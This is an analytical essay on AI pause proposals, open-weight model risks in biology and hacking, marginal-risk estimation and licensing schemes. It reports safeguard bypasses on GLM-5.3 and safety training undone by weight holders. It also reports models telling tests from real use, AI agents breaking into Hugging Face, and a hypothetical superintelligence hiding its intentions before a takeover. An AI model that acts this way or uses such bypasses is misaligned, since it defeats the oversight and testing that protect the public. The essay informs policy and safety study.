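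Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he did not sign. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023) quotes his reasoning about time. People had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the models of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which is sixty times the length of the proposed pause. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with a ceiling on compute that would come down as training methods improved. The falling ceiling would cover cheaper models like DeepSeek-V3, but it would also restrict smaller and smaller developers, including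 those who publish their weights.

### Why Emad Mostaque signed

Emad Mostaque was an unexpected signatory, since his company, Stability AI, had made Stable Diffusion freely available. His public remarks suggest that he was worried about powerful agents rather than the kind of model he published. In May 2023, he asked the BBC what it would mean to have agents "more capable than us that we cannot control" acting across the internet (Fortune, 2023). He guessed that such an AI would find humans boring and leave, but admitted he could be wrong and thought the question deserved public discussion.

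He had explained his views more fully in a talk in San Francisco the year before. He said AI was much less likely to kill everyone if it was diverse and designed to augment people's abilities, but that a narrow AI trained on Reddit probably would, especially if it was big. He also objected to unelected private companies controlling the technology, which is nearly the same as the letter's complaint about "unelected tech leaders". Someone with these opinions could consistently want to halt the largest closed models and keep publishing small open ones.

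Signing the pause letter also required nothing of Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, which Fortune noted was "racing ahead" with new products. But he seems to have kept his views on openness. When he resigned as chief executive in March 2024, the company said he was leaving to pursue decentralised AI.

### Could anyone have checked?

LAION's warning about secret progress would have been wrong if all the leading laboratories had paused in a way that outsiders could verify, as the letter asked, but there was little sign that they would. Ng thought it impractical to ask competing laboratories to slow down, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. A reader's comment under Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023) quotes a news report that Musk, the most famous signatory, had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March,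 thirteen days before the date on the letter, and had secured thousands of GPUs for it.

A company could easily have hidden a large training run from the public, but not from its suppliers. Matching GPT-4's compute within six months would have required about 8,400 GPUs like Meta's running continuously, and whoever sold or rented out the chips would have known the customer. An auditor with access to sales records and data centres could probably have found most violations, but no auditor had such access in 2023, and six months was very little time to arrange it. LAION was therefore probably right about any pause that could have started that spring, though not about every possible pause.

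But research was already happening in secret, and a pause could hardly have made OpenAI much more secretive than it had been about GPT-4. The disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues wanted would have helped outsiders check whether labs were observing a pause, and would have been useful even without one.

Verification also affects whether companies are willing to stop. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian six months after the letter that he had not expected it to halt the companies. Many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, he said, but "no company can pause alone". A leader who could see that competitors had stopped would have less reason to continue. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had adopted AI faster in the meantime.

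### Who would have gained

Spinellis (2023), in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that the threshold exactly matched the level of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI would have to wait while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. He thought that people who sincerely wanted to reduce the risks would have chosen a much lower threshold and a longer pause. Two weeks later Vessenes (2023), an investor, predicted the opposite effect. He called the letter "dangerous" because it would help OpenAI and its allies "consolidate their dominance" and extend their lead.

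Spinellis described the letter better. A competitor that is *L* months behind can keep working during a pause of *P* months until it reaches the threshold, so the leader's remaining advantage is roughly

lead after the pause = L − P, or zero if P is longer than L

Vessenes would be right about a pause that also stopped the weaker developers from advancing. The outcome depends on which developers the pause binds as well as on whether anyone can verify it.

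| | Outsiders can verify the pause | Nobody can verify the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **It binds only developers at the frontier** | Weaker developers catch up with the leaders | Weaker developers catch up, and a leader that cheats pulls ahead in secret |
| **It binds every developer at its current level** | The leaders keep their lead | Honest developers stay where they are, and any developer that cheats moves up in secret |

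The 2023 letter proposed a verified pause for frontier developers, which would have been bad for OpenAI and good for open models. But the permanent rules that the institute wanted afterwards would favour large companies, which can pay for audits and insurance more easily than small ones can. That is part of why Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, later wrote an essay against licensing.

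The fear of entrenchment returned in 2026. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would consolidate the leading laboratories' power just as many others were trying to catch up. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say that stricter scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. This is a reasonable objection to rules that make it costly to release a model, but a weak one to a halt that stops only the leaders.

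Some people feared that other countries would catch up during a pause, and the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was not long enough. For open models this was plausible in 2023. The first model with published weights and more training compute than GPT-4's estimated total was Llama 3.1, which came out 16 months after GPT-4. If open models were 16 months behind, a six-month pause would have left OpenAI ten months ahead of them. Geoffrey Miller, another signatory, added in a comment under Stein-Perlman's post that Americans had used the same fear to justify building the atomic and hydrogen bombs, when their rivals were far from having either.

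The reply no longer works. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work takes a person. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, which amounts to a lag of 4.4 months. The task length that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months. If closed models stood still and open ones kept improving at that rate, the open ones would draw level after

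3.9 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 3.1 months

A six-month pause that applied only to the leading closed laboratories would therefore erase their lead by about halfway through. Catching up might take longer in practice, because many developers train partly on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation, and would have no new leading models to learn from during the pause.

### Open weights and a slowdown in 2026

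In July 2026 Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he thinks open models speed up the adoption of AI about as much as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models. If a free competitor soon matches every leading model, investors have less reason to pay for the next training run.

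Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and can charge extra only until an open model catches up. To recover the money, it needs to earn an additional $62.5 million a month if its lead lasts 16 months, or $250 million a month if it lasts four. The example exaggerates, because customers don't all leave on the day a free alternative appears, but it shows why the length of the lead matters so much to investors.

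*Open-source communism*, a blog post replying to Ball, compares model weights to programming languages. Google and Microsoft give their languages away and have easily funded them because they benefit from what developers build around them. The post predicts that American laboratories will likewise win through better tools and integrations. This may well be true of Google, which has many other products, but it is less reassuring for a company that mainly sells access to its models.

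Some evidence supports Ball's mechanism. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models limit what everyone else can charge, even without winning much of the market. In October, Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for the closed one. But he notes that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before, so the effect on the leading laboratories has so far been modest.

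Even if Ball is right, falling returns are a poor substitute for a pause. Nobody can choose when they take effect or at what level of capability, and a laboratory short of money may cut safety work as well as training. The effect may also partly reverse itself, since open developers who rely on distillation will slow down when frontier laboratories do, which lengthens the frontier lead again.

Open weights can also make a slowdown harder, because they spread capability to people not bound by any agreement. How much this matters depends on what those people can do with it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of clever algorithms, which would have let anyone who obtained one become a frontier laboratory. Progress has instead required enormous amounts of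 compute, so people who download a model can use it but mostly can't build a better one. A published model may therefore add millions of users but few developers that a pause on frontier training would need to cover.

Several of the companies and people who want to slow frontier AI development also support open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) compares the letters published that summer. On 24 July, a group of companies that eventually grew to 235 published a defence of open-weight models, which OpenAI signed later. They argue in the letter, on Microsoft's (2026) website, that open weights stop the gains from AI concentrating in a few hands. OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was published four days after the first letter.

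Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed only the letter on pacing, but in Anthropic's statement he too rejected a ban on open-weight models. According to The Next Web (2026), he wanted to require safety tests, keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments and stop industrial-scale distillation. Chip controls and limits on distillation would both tend to widen the gap between open and closed models. They would give the leading developers more room to slow down and would also benefit Anthropic's business.

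Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove too dangerous to continue, but he opposes spending effort on a ban now. He bases this on whether society can wait for a first disaster before acting. He thinks it can't wait with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to take over. He thinks it can wait with criminals using open models, because governments would react to the first serious attack long before such attacks became common. He concedes that progress might be too fast for that when the threat is biological weapons. He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out treat this as collateral damage.

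He also takes comfort from the lead of about six months that closed models have over open ones, which would give closed developers time to warn everyone and prepare defences. If a halt applied only to closed laboratories, open models would catch up and their developers would be at the frontier. The halt would then achieve little unless it covered them too. It could hold open developers to the same training limit as everyone else and still let them publish the weights of models below it.

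The ceiling on training compute would have to include fine-tuning. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a pause in which the weights of models as strong as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are open to all, and each team may update them every year with perhaps a hundredth of the compute used to train them. People would keep many of the benefits of AI while the largest training runs stopped. But for a model like GPT-4, a hundredth would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what Meta used to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from scratch. If a hundred teams took turns, each starting from the weights the last one had published, they could together spend as much compute as the original training run without breaking the rule.

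## Misuse and the impossibility of recalling released weights

A limit on training does nothing about weights that are already public. On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had prepared for that problem, and gave him nine days to answer. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

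The senators accepted that publishing a model lets a larger community find and fix its flaws, that some research is hard to do on a closed system, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could entrench those companies. They also pointed out that criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. But they objected that the owner of a hosted model can respond to abuse, whereas LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors".

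The senators' examples were weaker than their argument, because neither showed how much harm a downloadable model adds. When asked for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it, but a swindler can write such a note in a few minutes without help. The senators also wrote that pornographic deepfakes (faked images or videos of real people) feature women 96% of the time, but in the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. That article dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion, so people had made those videos with older tools.

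Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or on its own computers instead, and whether it had a rule for holding back models above a certain capability or size, but they did not propose a ban.

### The argument in four steps

In September 2023 a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued more carefully against publishing the weights of highly capable models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They worried about models that might soon match or beat people at a broad range of mental work. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical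 infrastructure.

1. Users can remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite repeated findings that people who hold a model's weights can undo its safety training.
2. The developer cannot monitor what people do with the model. It may see how many people download the weights, which reveals very little about what they do next.
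3. The developer cannot withdraw access. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have taken it back. As Seger and colleagues put it, "there is no 'undo' function".
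4. People may discover a dangerous capability only after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss things. The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

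Together, these steps mean that a developer has to make the right decision at release, using tests that cannot rule out a mistake. The steps do not show that a mistake is likely. Nobody will need to recall a model that can do nothing dangerous, which is why Seger and colleagues limited their argument to highly capable models.

Advocates of open models often reply that the same was once said of open-source software. Anyone, including criminals, can read the code of Linux, and this has made it more secure because so many people find and fix its flaws. Seger and colleagues doubted that the comparison would hold for advanced models. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but finding and correcting a fault in a model takes slow and expensive research, and the correction may not work. Even if it does, the developer cannot make people install the corrected model.

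The last point applies to software too, since many computers run programs with known flaws. But failing to update a web browser mostly puts the user at risk, while someone who keeps an old model because it will help with an attack endangers other people and has a strong reason not to update.

Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They thought such a model might become safe to release later, once safety methods had improved and society was better prepared. In practice they were recommending a delay, which has drawbacks.

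### What a year of waiting is worth

A hypothetical example can show when delaying release is worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit a year for three years. If the developer hosts the model for the first year instead, that year's benefit is only 6 units, because fewer people can study and adapt the model. The developer then publishes the weights if no danger has appeared, and the benefit rises to 10 units a year. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous capability nobody has noticed. If it does, people discover the capability after the first year, and it causes 200 units of harm if the weights are already public.

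The expected values are

publish at once: 3 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 10

host first: 6 + 0.9 × 2 × 10 = 24

Hosting the model first loses 4 units in the first year and has a 10% chance of losing another 20 over the next two years, for an expected loss of 6 units. Because it avoids an expected harm of 20 units, the developer should wait even though the model is 90% likely to be safe.

The example assumes that a year of hosting always reveals any danger, that the hosted model does no harm in the meantime, and that nobody steals the weights. It also assumes that a developer that finds a danger shuts the model down and gets nothing more from it, that benefits in the third year count as much as benefits in the first, and that none of the harm would happen if the developer kept the weights back.

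Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Publish at once | Host for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 |
| The chance of danger is 1% instead of 10% | 28 | 25.8 |
| Hosting reveals the danger only half the time | 10 | 15 |
| 80% of the harm would happen anyway | 26 | 24 |

Waiting is the better choice if the chance of danger is above about 2.2%. At the original 10%, hosting first is still better as long as the year has more than a 22% chance of revealing the danger, even if an undetected danger later does its full 200 units of harm. This low threshold is reassuring because a year of hosting might well miss a danger that appears only when strangers fine-tune the model.

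The result is much more sensitive to how much of the harm would have happened anyway. If criminals could do 80% of it with other models or existing tools, publishing adds only 40 of the 200 units of harm, and the expected value of immediate release is 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 26, while hosting first is still worth 24. Both figures leave out the harm that happens in either case. The two choices are equal when 70% of the harm would happen anyway.

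That share can change while the developer waits. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that in mid-2026 the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so if a developer holds back a frontier model for a year, someone else may publish an equally capable one in the meantime. The sceptics of 2023 had no good way to estimate this share, and neither did Seger and colleagues.

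### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and a large group of colleagues argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. They proposed six steps for estimating this risk. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would attack and how, then assesses how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

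Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Under this framework, the senators' example of LLaMA writing a begging letter is poor evidence of added danger, because swindlers wrote such letters long before LLaMA existed. Sending thousands of personalised letters might be a real change, but an analyst would have to show that writing them had been the bottleneck.

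Sexual abuse imagery is a much stronger example. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The owner of a hosted image generator can block such requests and report the users who make them. The added harm from open weights is hard to deny here because the freedom to modify a model and run it in private is central to the misuse.

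Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the attacker the analyst assumes. A state weapons programme may not need a model's help, and a beginner may be unable to use it. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test a model. Otherwise two laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and get different answers because one imagined a lone student and the other a well-funded group.

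The choice of baseline is just as important. Suppose the best open model answers 50% of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that answers three percentage points more than the last. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, it can truthfully say that its release added little, but open models have gone from 50% to 80%. Kapoor and colleagues' framework avoids this problem if people follow it as written, because it starts from the risk without any open models.

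### Biological weapons

The threat is that someone with little training uses an open model to obtain a dangerous virus. Without open models, that person could still use scientific papers, search engines and hosted chatbots that refuse some questions. Existing defences include the difficulty of laboratory work and suppliers who screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

Gopal and colleagues (2023) tested part of this threat in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Participants pretended that they wanted to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and openly asked two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for help, side by side. The version with Meta's safeguards usually refused, while the version with the safeguards removed gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the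 virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire such agents, however good the original safeguards were.

Critics objected that the exercise had no control group. Nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the participants would have found the information without Llama 2, and it therefore cannot measure marginal risk. The comparison does support the narrower claim that Meta's safeguards made a large difference to the answers and that Meta could not keep them in place on a model with open weights. It did not test whether a person with the information could have made the virus.

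For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five without them (6.6%).

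With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may also have made success less likely.

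The leading models of mid-2025 were generally stronger than those the public could download, so if they made little difference to novices in the trial, open models of the time probably made little difference either. The trial did not compare open models with closed ones, but it is the best evidence against the claim that open weights had already enabled beginners to make biological weapons. It doesn't cover the much stronger models that developers have published since, or people who already have laboratory training.

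OpenAI made a more direct comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, o3, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already public, performed about as well as gpt-oss, so on this test the release added little to what open models could already do. It added considerably more compared with a world that had only closed models, because OpenAI could monitor people's use of o3. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

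There is also a gap between a high score on such a test and a finished weapon, as the novices' results suggest. But test results are becoming less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies mostly hosted their models and could add filters. A developer who got the same test results but planned to release the weights would have had far fewer options.

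Defending against the added risk would also be slow, since making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. The evidence so far shows that open models add a small risk in biology, but they could add a large one. How much weight a developer should give that possibility depends largely on how much it would regret being wrong.

### Hacking

Software attacks are easier to study, because testers can let a model attempt a complete attack in a simulation. Criminals could use open models to find vulnerabilities, write exploits (code that takes advantage of them) and break into networks. They have long had automated tools for parts of this work, and defenders have tools to find and repair the same flaws. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at automated searches for vulnerabilities and found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. A stronger model has since made such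 attacks a more urgent concern.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for real vulnerabilities. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

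On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious users, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

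The comparison somewhat flatters Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. Anthropic can screen requests on its own servers, but Z.ai can't screen requests to downloaded copies of its model, however carefully it trains the model. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in the tests, a determined user could have removed the refusals later. The bypass rates indicate how little skill a user needs, but they add nothing to what was already known about skilled users with their own copy of the weights.

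Fasano and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

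"At least once" is a low bar, but perhaps the right one for a model that an attacker can run without limit. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The owner of a hosted model could notice the repeated attempts and close the account. A criminal who has the weights doesn't face that risk, although failed attacks on a real network may alert its defenders. Irregular's result shows that an open model can carry out some complex attacks, but not, by itself, how often criminals use one this way or whether they could have done the same with other tools.

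Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of greater harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

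One of Lambert's examples shows why a capable model need not lead directly to disaster. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but an attacker would still need to get people to visit the site before the browser's developers fixed the flaw. Lambert's evidence from the first month is less convincing, because nobody can see what criminals do with their own copies of GLM-5.3. A month with few public reports of misuse is only weak evidence that they did little. Because open models are hard to monitor, their marginal risk is harder to measure.

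On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which provided some evidence from actual attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using software that was designed for authorised security tests and lets an AI agent carry out the work. The agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

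This is fairly direct evidence that criminals use open models. But some attackers get illegal access to hosted models instead, so keeping every model closed would not have stopped all of the attacks. The agency did not say how many attackers used each route. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, but nobody has published a figure that would tell us whether that share is closer to 20% or 80%.

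Open models also help the people who repair the damage. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face relied on an open model to analyse the attack because its questions triggered the security filters of closed ones. A hosted service could solve this by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

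The added risk from hacking is easier to reduce than the risk from biological weapons. Developers can patch vulnerable software within days, and the National Cyber Security Centre stressed that established security practice still works. However, a patch protects a system only once it is installed, and hospitals and small companies are often slow to install them. Faster attacks leave them less time to do so.

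### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Seger and colleagues suggested less risky ways to get three benefits of open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. Developers could give researchers and auditors structured access to closed models, or release models in stages and watch for problems at each one. Laboratories could collaborate under secure conditions, and the public could take part in decisions about how companies develop and govern their models.

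Structured access is a good substitute for released weights in some research, but companies have been slow to offer it in full. It exists mainly in policy papers, so it is a poor reason to give up released weights, which researchers can use today.

The wider control that open release provides is even harder to replace. A university with a vote on a company's policies cannot run the model after the company withdraws it. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. The alternatives to open release can reduce that concentration only if the company accepts real limits on its own decisions.

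Staged release has been more useful in practice. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the announcement. The interval gave defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers had a comparable model, though it did not prevent the capability from spreading.

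Z.ai copied part of this approach by first sharing GLM-5.3 with selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after a two-week delay, anyone could download the 320-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting vulnerabilities.

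Two weeks, much shorter than the year in the earlier example, is enough time to run a set of tests but not to learn much from ordinary use or repair many programs. Z.ai also described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two work only on computers that the operator controls. The training is part of the released weights, but users can undo it.

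### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Casper and colleagues examine whether developers could build more durable protection into the model itself. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing the model's refusals then gives a user access to less of this material. Ordinary safety training instead teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has.

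Several research groups have substantially reduced what models know about biological risks by filtering their training data. One method took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the results may differ because of details in how developers filter, which developers often do not disclose. Across the studies, the effects of filtering seem more durable when it removes material about a whole scientific field than when it aims to prevent a general tendency, such as toxic language.

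Hacking is a difficult case for filtering. A model needs to recognise a vulnerability to repair it, and the same knowledge helps an attacker exploit it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. A developer might have to make its model worse at ordinary security work to make it safer, whereas Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to be better at that work.

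Another approach is to train a model so that later attempts to make it harmful are slow or expensive. This could stop casual misuse, and it would matter a great deal if making the model harmful took as much work as training a new one, rather than an afternoon. No method has come close to guaranteeing this. The MIT Technology Review article cites a recent preprint in which none of the current approaches withstood every attack, and Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo the safeguards on any model.

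Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can at least test what the model could do after someone modifies it. Seger and colleagues asked in 2023 that risk assessments consider this, and OpenAI assessed gpt-oss this way in 2025. Casper and colleagues want more rigorous tests of this kind, and more rigorous methods for tracing modified models and studying their use after release. Tracing cannot recall a released model, but it could show later developers which harms followed, providing some of the evidence that estimates of marginal risk still lack.

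## Licensing proposals and the treatment of open models in law

On 16 May 2023, three weeks before Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about LLaMA, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told their subcommittee that companies like his should need a government licence. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before deployment, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would check that it met the standards.

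Altman wanted to spare open-source projects most of this. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover, Altman said the easiest approach was to set a threshold for training compute, which could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Developers of weaker models, including open ones, would face lighter rules. He still wanted some rules for them because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

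Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported licences and compared them to the approval of new drugs. But he warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency might achieve little except to impose so much work "that only the big players can do it". Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked its own scientists.

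Six days later Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a more ambitious plan. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems. Companies and open-source projects could build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The three men did not say where the threshold should be. But they thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, so LLaMA would presumably have been exempt.

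This exemption from licences and audits would apply to any model below the threshold, whether open or closed, and an open project above it would face the same inspectors as OpenAI. Unless the authority kept raising the threshold, the exemption would also help open developers less each year as their models improved.

### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a licensing scheme in much more detail that July. Twenty-four people wrote it, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Jess Whittlestone, who had objected in March to OpenAI deciding alone whether GPT-4 was safe to release. It dealt with foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, whether or not anyone had yet shown that they did. As a rough guide to which models these might be, it mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, about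 4.5 times the estimate for GPT-4.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that experts from companies, universities and civil society begin by writing safety standards. Developers would report to a regulator on the models they were building, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. Governments could at first rely on companies to certify themselves, then create an authority with the power to fine them or bar them from the market. The proposal would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

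Under the licensing scheme Anderljung and colleagues described, a developer would need a deployment licence to offer a frontier model widely, and would have to keep meeting the standards to retain it. The government might also require a licence before training. To get one, the developer would have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a record of safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a training run. Anderljung and colleagues argued for acting this early because someone can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a model heavily internally without deploying it. The United States already requires permission to test experimental aircraft and to possess certain dangerous pathogens.

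The developer and outside experts would test the finished model, and the results would determine how the developer could deploy it. The table lists the four outcomes Anderljung and colleagues suggested. The last column is an inference from their rules.

| Result of the tests | What the developer may do | Could it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is very unlikely, even if people later improve the model | Deploy it without special restrictions | Yes |
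| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Deploy it with close monitoring, for example for 12 months, and keep the weights from high-risk recipients | Not before the monitoring ends |
| Severe risks, but also some safe uses | Check who the customers are, limit fine-tuning and forbid certain uses | No |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reliably reduce | Not deploy it, guard it against theft and consider deleting it | No |

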